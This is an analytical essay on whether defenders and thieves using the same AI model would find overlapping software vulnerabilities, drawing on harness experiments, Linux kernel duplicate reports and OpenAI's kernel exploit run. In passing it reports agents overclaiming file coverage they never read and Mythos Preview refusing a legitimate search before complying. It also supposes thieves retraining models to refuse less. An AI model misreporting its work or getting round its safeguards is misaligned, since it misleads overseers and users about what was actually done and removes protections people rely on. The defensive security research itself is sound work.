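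Fort acknowledged that his tests gave an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. He answers the general objection by arguing that a good harness narrows the search anyway, so cheap models could examine every function in a codebase. Whether that works depends on how often they raise false alarms. After a reader challenged him, Fort showed several of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and most still labeled it vulnerable. Only GPT-OSS-120b correctly judged both the vulnerable and repaired versions every time. A model that flags most functions, safe or not, will flag nearly every bug, but someone else will have to separate the real bugs from the false alarms.

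The disagreement affects estimates of overlap. If every run finds a bug when shown the right function, two parties using the model appear certain to both find it. But when given the whole file, GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD bug in only 25% of runs. At that rate, there would be a 19% chance that a thief's single run finds the bug and the defender's single run misses it. The detection rate would probably be even lower in a search of an entire operating system. Tests that point at the right function are more relevant after a fix becomes public, because the fix shows attackers where to look. Fort's results suggest that many attackers would not need a stolen frontier model to understand the flaw at that stage.

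AISLE has since claimed success at unguided discovery as well. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort says the company's system matches Mythos Preview at finding zero-days in heavily tested software. In a comment on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, he said that Mythos Preview had found one vulnerability in curl, a widely used data transfer tool, and that AISLE found six more after that scan and the resulting repairs. Mythos Preview had missed those six, but because AISLE used a different system, they don't show how many a second search with Mythos Preview would have found.

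## How instructions, tools and budget change which bugs a model finds

Researchers who repeat a search usually keep the instructions, tools and budget the same, but a defender and a thief probably wouldn't have all three in common. Copying a model's weights does not copy the defender's harness, so the thief must decide separately where to look, what to look for and how much to spend. The two could therefore search different code for different types of bug, even with identical weights.

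### What a harness determines

A model can only process a limited amount of text at once, so a harness has to control which code it reads. The internet company Cloudflare ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own codebases. Its report, *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), estimates that one session of an ordinary coding agent usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of what needs checking in 100,000 lines of code. The figure looks more like an impression than a measurement, but it explains why Cloudflare stopped giving the model a whole codebase at once.

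A model that chooses which files to read may skip many of them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported on 240 files of mathematical proofs after opening only 21. Another agent reviewed 221 files of source code and never opened 54 of them. It read the files dealing with money and access rights in full and mostly ran keyword searches on the rest. All the planted defects were in files it had read, so skipping the others did no harm in this case. But a stolen copy with the same priorities would probably skip similar files, unless a harness assigned it every file.

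A model may open the right file and still miss the bug. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), two general coding agents found an average of 60% of a set of known C and C++ vulnerabilities. Some misses occurred because a tool recognised a risky function but did not examine every place that used it.

Cloudflare's harness divides each program into areas and pairs each area with a type of attack, such as command injection, in which an attacker's input runs as a system command. About fifty agents work on these pairs at once. They flag areas they have covered thinly, and the harness queues those areas again, partly because the model tends to drift towards types of attack that have already led to bugs. In a later version, the model can add new types of attack to suit each program.

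The bug types on the list affect what a search finds. Most of the zero-days that Carlini and colleagues describe are memory errors, partly because a tool called AddressSanitizer can confirm them automatically. A thief who wants customer records from a website might look for missing permission checks instead. Refusals can also leave code unsearched. Mythos Preview at first refused to look for vulnerabilities in one of Cloudflare's projects, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. A thief who had retrained the model to refuse less could search code that the defender's copy had refused to examine.

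Checks on the findings remove real bugs along with false alarms. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model review its own reports, then re-examined those that 12 of the models had rejected. Counting each bug once per run and including ordinary programming errors, the models had kept 3,979 real bugs and discarded 455, or about 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol kept 98% of its real bugs, but one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro kept only 77%. A defender with thousands of reports needs strict checks, while a thief who needs only a few usable bugs can investigate reports that the defender would discard.

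The harness also determines when the search stops. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a harness that limits the number of tasks per codebase and runs extra passes until they find nothing new. Each extra pass costs about half as much as the first. But Cloudflare says new runs keep finding more bugs, so an empty pass may mean only that this harness has no new places to send the model.

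### Forty-five agents on 15 projects

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes one model producing two very different lists of bugs. Researchers used Mythos Preview to search 15 open-source projects in two ways. In the first, 45 agents received identical instructions, coordinated through a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings. Another agent decided which findings were new and valid. In the second, agents worked separately, each on an assigned section of code.

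| | Separate agents | Coordinating group |
|---|---|---|
| Where they searched | Assigned parts of each project's core directories | Wherever they chose |
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Vulnerabilities found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens per vulnerability | 310,000 | 102,000 |
| Found by both | 12 | 12 |

The group found almost 13 times as many vulnerabilities in total, but it used about four times as many tokens and searched more code. Roughly half its finds were outside the core directories. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens used per vulnerability found.

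The small overlap is harder to dismiss. If a defender had used the separate agents and a thief had used the group, the thief would have found 254 vulnerabilities that the defender missed, including about 120 in the core directories. If they had swapped methods, the thief would have found nine that the defender missed.

Equal budgets would have narrowed this gap but not closed it. The group found vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so it would have found about 64 with 6.5 million tokens. Even if those 64 had included all 12 shared finds, 52 would have been new to a defender using separate agents.

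The group's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular types of vulnerability. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches code review, concluded from the low overlap that the two approaches are complementary. That seems right, but the experiment changed the search area, budget and coordination together, so we can't tell how much coordination contributed.

Applying capture-recapture to the two lists gives an estimate of the total number of vulnerabilities:

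21 × 266 / 12 ≈ 466

This figure is unreliable, mainly because the separate agents had little or no chance of finding anything outside the core directories. Counting only the group's roughly 133 finds inside them gives a different estimate:

21 × 133 / 12 ≈ 233

The second figure covers only the core directories. It is based on just 12 shared finds, so its 95% range would run from about 150 to 300 even if every bug were equally easy to find. Differences in difficulty would lower the estimate, and the group's freedom to pursue other types of bug would raise it.

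The group's steady pace is another reason to doubt the estimate of 466 vulnerabilities. If that total were right, the group would already have found 57% of them, and its rate of new finds should have fallen by more than half, assuming that all the bugs were equally easy to find and that the agents did not improve. The rate stayed roughly constant. At that rate, running the group for twice as long would have produced 532 vulnerabilities, more than the estimated total.

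### Which models gain most from a better harness

Galea Curmi and Wilde tested the effect of instructions more directly by giving four models the same 150 or so files with different prompts. The minimal prompt was a few sentences asking for security flaws. The detailed prompt added a table of vulnerability types, examples of ways to get around login checks, and advice on avoiding false alarms. A third version also included a map of the code, made with the analysis tool CodeQL, that showed which functions call one another and where outside data enters.

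The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities per run, with the cost in brackets:

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | Detailed prompt and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 ($100) | 86.5 ($108) | 80.0 ($107) |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 ($6) | 91.5 ($20) | 87.0 ($5) |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 ($13) | 71.5 ($71) | 42.0 ($24) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 ($0.12) | 21.0 ($0.22) | 25.5 ($0.25) |

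The study mainly compares the first and last columns. Finds rose by 96% for Gemma, the weakest model, by 38% for GLM and by 20% for Composer, but did not rise for GPT-5.5. Galea Curmi and Wilde suggest that a strong model can already infer what the map would show.

Little of the improvement came from the map, though. Adding it to the detailed prompt helped only Gemma, and the other three models found fewer vulnerabilities. Budget may explain part of this. GLM's large gain from the detailed prompt came with a fivefold increase in cost, and its cost fell by two thirds when the researchers added the map. The results also varied a lot between runs. GPT-5.5 found 88 vulnerabilities in one run with the minimal prompt and 72 in the other, so the small differences in its row could be due to chance.

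The total number of bugs a model finds can stay steady while the bugs on the list change. Models given maps of the code focused less on passwords and keys written to log files and more on flaws that let an attacker make the server contact other machines.

Other evidence suggests that harnesses affect stronger models less. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a benchmark in which weaker models were more sensitive to the choice of harness. The security company Winfunc, which used GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six vulnerabilities in the web server NGINX, has been removing detailed instructions from its harness because newer models no longer need them. PentesterLab says that deciding where to look and what counts as proof still matters.

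Coding tests show the same trend. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five harnesses on 300 programming problems, all using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The best harness solved 147 problems and the five together solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four much newer models on 58 series of coding requests. Switching from a minimal harness to any of three others didn't raise any model's success rate, and 67% to 90% of the series had the same outcome after the switch. Some of the other outcomes probably changed by chance.

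These results may understate how much a harness affects a search for bugs. A coding request describes what the programmer wants, which narrows down where to look, but when the task is to find vulnerabilities, the model or its harness has to choose among thousands of places.

### Reading every file in turn

One solution is to give the model every file. Eddie Zhang tried this on phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. It had a flaw that let a logged-in user make the server load a file it shouldn't. No advisory existed when he ran the test. The public record, MITRE's *PHPIPAM Authenticated LFI* (2026), dates from 4 July.

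PentesterLab reports that frontier models found the flaw inconsistently and that an autonomous agent called Strix missed it after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens. A local model found it every time with a simple harness that went through the code file by file. Almost every model Zhang tested recognised the flaw once the review reached the right file, so the misses probably depended more on where the models looked than on how capable they were. But this is only one flaw, and the file-by-file review used 120 million tokens, twice as many as Strix.

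Fort's *System Over Model* describes a much larger test by AISLE. The company's scanner gave GPT-5.4 nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model, roughly 35,000 files from the FreeBSD kernel. Hundreds of findings passed the automated checks. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 that ranked highest and reported several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one in the same component where Mythos Preview had found its best-known FreeBSD flaw. Another was a memory error about 26 years old, whose severity the FreeBSD security team had not yet judged. All the work, including a scan of OpenBSD and tests of other models, cost under $100.

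The finds don't prove that Mythos Preview couldn't detect these bugs. Anthropic's harness started with the files most likely to contain vulnerabilities and may not have reached some of the others, or it may have rejected the findings later.

AISLE's scanner mostly analyzes each file separately, so it can miss flaws that depend on several files. It reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had already found.

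Full coverage doesn't remove the need for repeated runs either. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* reran the scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files, and both seemed to miss the known flaw. Gemma-4-31B had hallucinated a length check, but it found the flaw in all 17 later scans of the same file. GPT-OSS-20b had found the flaw the first time, but a vote in the checking stage discarded it. The finding survived 11 of 14 later votes.

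False alarms are the main drawback. Gemma's first scan produced 30 accepted findings, of which one was a real defect. The same model then checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw, which cut the list to five.

### Copying the search method

A thief without the defender's harness could still build a similar one. Cloudflare has published the instructions it developed into its harness, and AISLE has released its simple scanner. Galea Curmi and Wilde used DeepSec, which is also open source. Cloudflare took about six weeks to turn its first set of instructions into a system covering 128 codebases, but a thief interested in only a few targets would need much less time.

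Models can also do much of this work. In SRLabs' *Beyond Fable*, a small Gemma model gave incomplete results when given one broad request, but useful findings when the researchers split the job into six narrow tasks. Claude could write such tasks from a list of file names alone. *MetaVul* (2026) describes a system that automatically improves a harness by testing it on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. A harness tuned with Claude Opus 4.6 also raised the accuracy of the newer Opus 5 by 14.7 percentage points. A thief could therefore prepare a harness with a public model before stealing a better one, although telling a vulnerable function from its repaired version is much easier than searching a whole program.

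If both sides ask the same model to design their harnesses, they may get similar designs. Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to improve its own harness. Anthropic found that agents running the same model in similar circumstances often make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently picked the name "mvp-game-loop" for their copy of a project. A thief who accepted the stolen model's first suggestions would probably search more like the defenders than a thief who deliberately tried something unusual.

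### Several harnesses or more runs of one

Two parties with the same model are likely to recognise the same bugs when they look at the same code with similar instructions. Sharing a model is much weaker evidence that they will look at the same code, keep the same findings or stop at the same point. The overlap between repeated runs is therefore best treated as an estimate of the overlap between a defender and a thief who copies the defender's method.

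If the model read the right code but missed a bug by chance, another run may find it. If the harness never supplied the right file, only a different harness will help. In a test by the security company Aikido, described by PentesterLab, pooling three runs substantially improved coverage for most of the ten models. In the earlier example, where each setup either always or never found a given bug, using an unrelated setup for each of the ten runs would raise the share of middling bugs found from 30% to 97%. Real harnesses are more alike than that, so the benefit must be smaller.

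Anthropic's experiment shows that variety can also be a poor use of money. The separate agents used 6.5 million tokens and added nine vulnerabilities to the group's list. At its steady rate, the group would have found about 64 more with the same tokens, so a defender who wanted the longest list would have done better to keep the group running. That would have helped less against a thief using separate agents. The group used 27 million tokens to find 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities those agents found, so another 6.5 million might have found about three of the remaining nine.

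Fort reports that AISLE's main system found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had searched the code and maintainers had fixed the best-known bug Anthropic found. This supports using a second system, but AISLE's differed from Anthropic's in both model and harness, so the result can't separate the effects of the two.

Changing only the prompt may add less. Galea Curmi and Wilde's 48 runs with the detailed prompt found 776 confirmed flaws, including ordinary programming errors. Another 56 runs with other prompts and maps, using four of the same models on the same selection of files, added only 65 together with a second look at rejected reports. A defender choosing a second harness should therefore probably look first for one that searches different code, and only then for one that uses different prompts on the code already searched.

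## Independent discoveries of the same bugs by AI users in 2026

Outside controlled tests, researchers can rarely compare what two AI users found in the same software, because attackers hide the bugs they find and defenders publish only some of theirs. But maintainers can see when two people report the same bug. In 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began to see such duplicate reports every day.

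### Repeated reports to the Linux kernel

Willy Tarreau helps handle reports sent to the Linux kernel's private mailing list for security bugs. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted on 3 April, he said the list was receiving duplicates every day from people using the same or slightly different tools, which had never happened before. The total number of reports had also grown. About two years earlier, the list received two or three a week. Over the next year that rose to perhaps ten a week, and Tarreau blamed the whole increase on worthless AI-written reports. Since the start of 2026, five to ten reports had arrived every day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

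In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". In the message, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, he called the list that receives bug reports almost entirely unmanageable. He said people were spending their time forwarding reports or telling senders that someone had fixed the bug a week or a month earlier.

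The growth in reports would have produced far more duplicates even without shared tools, though those are also a natural explanation. Three reports in a week make three pairs, while 50 make 1,225. If any two reports in the same week had a 1% chance of describing the same bug, a list with three reports a week would get a duplicate once or twice a year, and a list with 50 would get about 12 a week, or roughly a quarter of its reports.

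The rise from almost no duplicate reports to daily ones is therefore weak evidence that two AI users are more likely to find the same bug than two people working by hand. It is still some evidence, because AI tools have probably widened the range of bugs people report, which on its own should make any two reports less likely to match. If the chance of a match has held steady or risen, the tools are probably leading people to the same bugs.

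### Treating AI-found bugs as public

On 3 May, Tarreau posted a draft of new documentation on what counts as a security bug. Torvalds replied three days later that the kernel project should go further and treat any security bug found by AI as public. Peisach (2026) quotes the exchange in *Documentation*. The project added the rule to its documentation for Linux 7.1, and the news site Phoronix reported the change on 16 May.

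The documentation's reason for the rule is that such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day", as quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. Finders should not post a reproducer (code or steps that trigger the bug), but should mention that they have one and let maintainers ask for it privately.

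Torvalds gave two reasons at a conference that month, according to *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), an opinion piece in The Register. He thought that AI-found bugs were hardly ever secret, and that a private list made duplication worse because reporters could not see what others had sent. The second reason makes the list harder to use as evidence. On a public list, someone who finds a known bug may see the earlier report and not report it again. The kernel's duplicate reports could therefore fall now that reporting is more open, even if people still find the same bugs just as often.

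The kernel project kept the rule when it revised its instructions in late 2026. Developers now post the fix and its description openly and send the report and reproducer privately to the maintainers. Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that other people are probably already working on an exploit, so an embargo (an agreement to keep a bug secret until a set date) would only delay the fix. For other bugs, the project usually limits secrecy to seven days.

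The rule is based on the security team's experience and gives no count of how many bugs had several finders or how far apart the reports were. But if reports of the same bug often arrive on the same day, chance is an unlikely explanation. A bug introduced in January 2017 had been in the kernel for about 3,400 days by May 2026, so if two people found it on the same day, they had probably both just started using a new model or read about a similar bug.

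Jeremy Stanley, an engineer at the Open Infrastructure Foundation, had considered a similar policy in April. According to iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*, he was tempted to assume that others could easily find any vulnerability discovered with a language model, and to stop working on such bugs under embargo. He also suggested that people handling secret bugs avoid using language models to write the patches or descriptions.

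The developer Greg Dahlman objected that embargoes last at most 14 days, much less than the time needed to train a new model. A model is therefore unlikely to be trained on one user's secret bug and reveal it to another user before the embargo ends. But two users can also find the same bug independently. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, said that different groups do report the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. He agreed with Dahlman, however, that AI had made bugs much easier to find but not to fix, and that shorter embargoes would not solve this.

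### The 30% duplicate figure

The most widely quoted number comes from Christopher Robinson, chief security architect of the Open Source Security Foundation. He told Vaughan-Nichols that "roughly 30 percent of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates" and expected the problem to grow now that anyone with a $20 AI subscription could do security research. His remark doesn't include a time period or a total.

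The figure could also be a share of reports or a share of bugs. If 30 of 100 reports are duplicates, the 100 reports describe 70 different bugs. The number of those bugs with a second finder could be anywhere from one, if all 30 duplicates describe the same bug, to 30 (43%), if each describes a different bug.

If Robinson meant a share of reports, the closest comparison from the human era is Atefi and colleagues' study of browser bugs, in which duplicates made up 15.4% of valid reports for Chromium and 20.8% for Firefox. Linux's figure is higher, even though kernel developers often fix bugs within days and Chromium's stable releases took 81 days on average. This would suggest much faster rediscovery if the Linux duplicates all arrived before the fixes. However, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, a significant part of all reports concern bugs that developers have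 already fixed. If Robinson's 30% includes these, people had much longer than a few days to produce the duplicates. The browser figures also exclude invalid reports and repeat reports by the same person, which Robinson's may include.

Herr and colleagues' figure of 12.7% for four projects is a share of bugs, so it is comparable to Robinson's figure only if that is also a share of bugs. Even then, the comparison is limited because the 12.7% covers mostly severe flaws.

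Torvalds put the overlap far higher, saying that if you found a bug with AI, 100 other people found it too. If all 101 reported it, 99% of reports would be duplicates. A 30% duplicate rate means an average of 1.4 reports per bug. Many finders may not report the bug, and his number was probably a warning to people reporting bugs, not an estimate.

### OpenAI's search of the kernel

These figures come from many people searching mostly separately. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes one very large run of an automated system, which found 948 vulnerabilities that let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux machine. Security researchers call this local privilege escalation, since the attacker must already have some access to the machine.

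*OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) explains how the system divided the work among several kinds of agent. Scout agents chose parts of the code worth auditing, and analyst agents read them and flagged suspicious logic. Triage agents then started virtual machines to check whether each flaw was real. Exploit agents tried to turn the real flaws into attacks that worked against modern defences, such as randomising where the kernel sits in memory. The system also drafted patches for people to review.

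Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) gives the number left at each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws analysed | 2,308 |
| Vulnerabilities reproduced | 1,724 |
| Working exploits | 1,169 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities exploited | 948 |

In the last step, OpenAI compared the exploits and the fixes they required, and reduced 1,169 exploits to 948 vulnerabilities. If it had reported every exploit to maintainers separately, 221 of the reports (19%) would have been duplicates, all from one searcher.

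OpenAI had run a similar search in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The October run used a newer model that was unreleased at the time, which Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies as GPT-6 Cyber.

| | July run | October run |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct vulnerabilities exploited | 166 | 948 |
| Model costs | $513,690 | $1.21 million |
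| Cost per vulnerability | about $3,090 | $1,279 |

The October run found 5.7 times as many vulnerabilities but cost 2.4 times as much. At October's average cost per vulnerability, July's budget would have paid for about 400, or 2.4 times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol exploited in July. The real number would probably have been higher, because the first finds in a search tend to be the cheapest. The newer model also searched a kernel with three more months of fixes, although OpenAI may have improved other parts of the system besides the model.

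This comparison suggests that defenders who search with one model could miss most of the vulnerabilities that a thief with a better model could exploit. Even if all 166 July vulnerabilities were still unfixed and the October run found every one, the other 782 it found were new. A defender relying on the July list would have lacked at least 82% of the vulnerabilities the October model could exploit.

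Some of those 782 may have come from code added after July. The July model may have noticed others but been unable to exploit them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (June 2026) describes an earlier kernel search in which GPT-5.5-Cyber identified hundreds of issues but automatically produced only 24 privilege escalation exploits. A defender can fix a flaw without being able to exploit it, so counting exploits probably understates the older model's value for defense.

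### What the publicly discussed third counts

*OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were publicly discussing a third of the flaws. The underlying numbers don't support the conclusion that others had independently found a third of OpenAI's bugs.

According to Radar Digital, after ten days of searching and analysis, the kernel already contained fixes for 61 of the vulnerabilities. Developers were preparing patches for another 43 and publicly discussing 299. Those 299 are 32% of the 948, so they are almost certainly the third that Fadilpašić mentions.

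The number describes each bug's status at the end of the ten days, regardless of who started the discussion. Other people probably started some of the discussions, since Radar Digital notes that the figures partly reflect independent work by Linux developers. OpenAI could have started many of the others, because it had forwarded hundreds of reports and proposed patches, and under the kernel's rule, people who find bugs with AI are supposed to handle them in public. Some of the bugs may also have been on public lists before the run began, because Google's automated kernel tester, syzbot, publicly posts the crashes it finds, and developers don't fix all of them promptly.

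If the three groups don't overlap and other people had found every bug in them first, the rediscovery rate would be 403 of 948, or 43%. If nearly all the activity came from OpenAI's reports, the rate would be close to zero. To narrow this range, someone would have to compare the date of the first public message about each bug with the date OpenAI's system found it. Even then, the count would miss anyone who had found one of the other 545 bugs without disclosing it.

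### How Dirty Frag lost its embargo

The best-known Linux collision of 2026 is poor evidence about AI. At the end of April, researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a privilege escalation flaw involving the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of files in memory. Hyunwoo Kim then reported Dirty Frag, an attack that chains two bugs of the same family in different parts of the kernel. The developers agreed to keep it secret until 12 May to give Linux distributions time to prepare patches.

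On 7 May someone else published an attack called Copy Fail 2, and Kim disclosed Dirty Frag before all the patches were ready. The other finder, who gave iTnews the name Trevor, had not known about the embargo. He noticed the flaw in a public commit to the kernel's source code and said he had used no AI.

Copy Fail 2 appears to be half of Dirty Frag. Turning off two kernel modules that handle encrypted network traffic blocks Copy Fail 2, but blocking Dirty Frag requires turning off a third as well. The two would not count as a match under a strict rule that both finders must describe the same attack, but the overlap was enough to end the embargo.

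Trevor's account gives a simpler explanation for this collision than AI's power to find security holes, which Vaughan-Nichols illustrates with Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and a related bug, Fragnesia. Copy Fail had drawn attention to one part of the kernel, and a public change showed a careful reader where the next bug was. Torvalds told the Minneapolis conference that a blog post explaining the security implications of another recent fix appeared within three hours. An attacker can exploit this kind of leak without finding the bug independently.

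AI tools probably make it more likely that a public disclosure will lead separate groups to the same bugs. In OpenAI's open-source programme, the security company Trail of Bits built a system that reads past CVE records, extracts the pattern behind each flaw and searches other code for similar mistakes. Its engineers found the models especially good at this, and the search turned up many more issues. Anyone can build a similar tool from the same public records. If two groups do, both will search for the same variants of a newly published vulnerability at about the same time, even if they use different models.

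### Four of six dnsmasq vulnerabilities

OpenAI has also reported that Codex, its coding agent, flagged patterns matching four of six vulnerabilities in dnsmasq before they were public (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The vulnerabilities later received CVE numbers and fixes. Dnsmasq is a small program that many home routers use to look up internet addresses and assign local ones.

This comparison is relevant to the threat from a thief because it measures how many of the bugs that came to light a defender's AI had already noticed. If a thief had the same six bugs, a defender who acted on everything Codex flagged would have closed four and left two open.

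Six vulnerabilities are too few to give a reliable rate. If each had the same, independent chance of being flagged, the 95% confidence interval for four of six would run from 22% to 96%. Matching a pattern is also a weaker result than confirming a vulnerability. If Codex flagged hundreds of harmless places as well, a maintainer might not have picked out the four real bugs in time. The sample includes only vulnerabilities that someone eventually reported, so any that an attacker found and kept secret are missing from the count.

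### The Firefox entries at Pwn2Own

There is occasionally indirect evidence that someone else had secretly found the same bug. During a safety evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 identified a flaw in how Firefox runs WebAssembly, a compact format for programs on web pages. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, patched the flaw two days before the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in May 2026. OpenAI says the patch led contestants to withdraw five of the six registered Firefox entries, and nobody successfully attacked Firefox at the contest.

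If all five had depended on that bug, up to six parties would have found it independently, and without the withdrawals the public would have known of only one of them. The organisers' published collision rates excluded these entries because the contestants never attempted their attacks.

OpenAI's account doesn't prove that all five shared the bug. Other changes in the same update might have broken some of the attacks, and contestants can withdraw without explaining why. Those who did have the bug may also have found it because a contest attack on a browser usually begins in the part that runs code from web pages, so six teams can easily end up searching the same small area.

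### Bugs that duplicate counts miss

Duplicate counts for AI users, like those for human bug hunters, miss anyone who keeps a bug secret and stay low where maintainers fix bugs quickly. OpenAI's researchers reported three flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that developers fixed within days of introducing them, so few other people could have searched that code before the fixes.

Trail of Bits engineers checked every finding in OpenAI's programme and removed duplicates before submitting anything to maintainers. This saves maintainers work, but it also removes evidence of how often the searches found the same bug.

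Vulnerability databases are also of little use for measuring how often AI users find the same bugs. Lbath and colleagues found that only 2.4% to 2.8% of CVE records in each quarter of 2026 name an AI system as a finder, in a year when the total number of records more than doubled. If two people find the same bug with the same model, the record usually won't show it.

Duplicate counts can also rise because more reports are valid, even if the searches are no more alike. Lbath and colleagues put the share of valid reports about the data transfer tool curl at about 5% in 2025. In 2026, curl's maintainer described a high volume of high-quality reports, mostly about bugs of low or medium severity. Suppose that 1,000 reports arrive in batches of 100, and that any two valid reports have a 1% chance of describing the same bug. If five reports in each batch were valid, there would be about one pair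 of valid duplicates within the batches. If 50 were valid, there would be more than 100 pairs.

Bugs found by only one party attract much less attention. AISLE reported six in curl that Mythos Preview had missed. Anthropic made about a thousand attempts on OpenBSD's code before announcing Mythos Preview in April, and in June OpenAI reported that its models had found a 23-year-old flaw there. Anthropic may have missed that flaw, or found it without publishing it.

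### One thief among many searchers

Even a perfect count of duplicates would measure the chance that *anyone* else finds a bug. A defender worried about a stolen model needs to know the chance that one particular party does. Suppose 20 other people search the kernel, and each has a 2% chance of finding a bug that a defender has just reported. The chance that at least one of them finds it is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

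This is close to Robinson's figure, but any one of the 20 has only a 2% chance. A thief with the same ability and budget as the others would have found very few of the defender's bugs.

A well-funded thief might be much more likely than a hobbyist to find any given bug on the defender's list. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on one run, and most people who report kernel bugs probably spend far less. If the thief had a 60% chance of finding each bug, they would find more of the defender's bugs than all 20 hobbyists combined. The overlap between a defender and a thief could therefore vary widely for the same duplicate rate.

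These users also work mainly with public models, whereas a thief would want a restricted one. Many of the at least 782 additional vulnerabilities that OpenAI exploited in October probably could not have been found by people with ordinary subscriptions, so those people's reports are weak evidence of who else could find them. A thief with the October model could have searched for the same bugs as OpenAI, but OpenAI's figures come from a single run, so they don't show how many of those bugs a second run would have found.

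## Whether repeated searching uses up a codebase's bugs

Fixing a bug keeps a thief from using it, but the thief may have plenty of others to choose from. That depends on whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense, a question Bruce Schneier raised in *The Atlantic* in May 2014. A fix noticeably reduces what an attacker could find only if vulnerabilities are sparse. In a speech at the Black Hat security conference that August, Dan Geer suggested that the US government outbid everyone else for zero-days and publish them all, which would be worthwhile only if there were few enough to buy.

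### What a thief gains in each case

Suppose that one search of a program finds 50 bugs. That could be half of the 100 bugs in the program, or 0.5% of 10,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all the bugs are equally easy to find and that defenders fix everything they find before searching again. A thief then makes one search of the same kind:

| Searches by defenders | Thief finds, if the program began with 100 bugs | Thief finds, if it began with 10,000 |
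|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 49.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 48.8 |
| 20 | Almost none | 45.2 |

In the program with 10,000 bugs, 20 searches lead to about 950 fixes, which hardly affects the thief. In the program with 100 bugs, five searches leave only about three. A thief who needs only one bug would still have about a 79% chance of finding one, and five more searches would cut that chance to about 5%.

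The results of repeated AI runs look more like those for the program with 100 bugs. If a program had 10,000 bugs that were equally hard to find, two searches that each found 50 would have only about a one-in-five chance of sharing at least one. In most of the tests described earlier, two runs with the same model and harness shared more than half their finds. A given setup therefore seems to draw most of its finds from a limited pool. The pool could be small because the program has few bugs, or because the setup can detect only a few of them.

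### Two early studies that disagreed

Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005) looked for signs that years of bug hunting had left fewer bugs to find, using the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of published vulnerabilities. He reasoned that a released version of a program contains a fixed number of bugs. If people fix bugs as they find them, and the remaining ones don't become easier to find, the rate of discovery should fall by the same percentage every quarter. The total can then be calculated from the starting rate and how fast it falls. For example, if people start by finding ten bugs a quarter, and a bug goes unfound for 12 quarters on average, the program began with about 120. If the rate never falls, the method puts no limit on the number of bugs.

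Rescorla tested Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 vulnerabilities each. He found no reliable downward trend in any of them. The best fit for Solaris implied that half its bugs would still be unfound after about eight years, but the margin of error was wide enough to include much faster depletion or none.

He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year the affected software first came out. Discoveries fell clearly only in the 1999 group, at a pace that implied people would find half of its bugs in about 20 months. The 1997, 1998 and 2000 groups showed no clear fall.

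The failure to detect depletion does not show that there was none. FreeBSD's 39 vulnerabilities, spread over about three years, are too few to reveal a gradual decline. Seven of the eight trend lines sloped downwards, though part of that could be due to the cut-off date, which left people less time to find the newest bugs.

A year later, Ozment and Stuart Schechter did find a decline. Their *Milk or Wine* (2006) followed the operating system OpenBSD through 15 versions over seven and a half years. They separated bugs already in the first of those versions from those that arrived later. The original bugs made up 62% of all reported vulnerabilities, and the rate at which people reported them fell slowly over the period. The median original bug survived for at least 2.6 years after the study period began.

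Ozment and Schechter dated bugs by tracing them through OpenBSD's source code, while Rescorla used the release date of the earliest version that ICAT listed as affected. Finders often checked only recent versions, so some of his bugs looked younger than they were. He pointed out that this would exaggerate depletion, so it can't explain why he found so little depletion. A more likely reason is that Ozment and Schechter studied a single system for longer, and that its developers were known for auditing their code. Neither study measured how many people were searching, so a fall in reports could also mean that bug hunters had lost interest.

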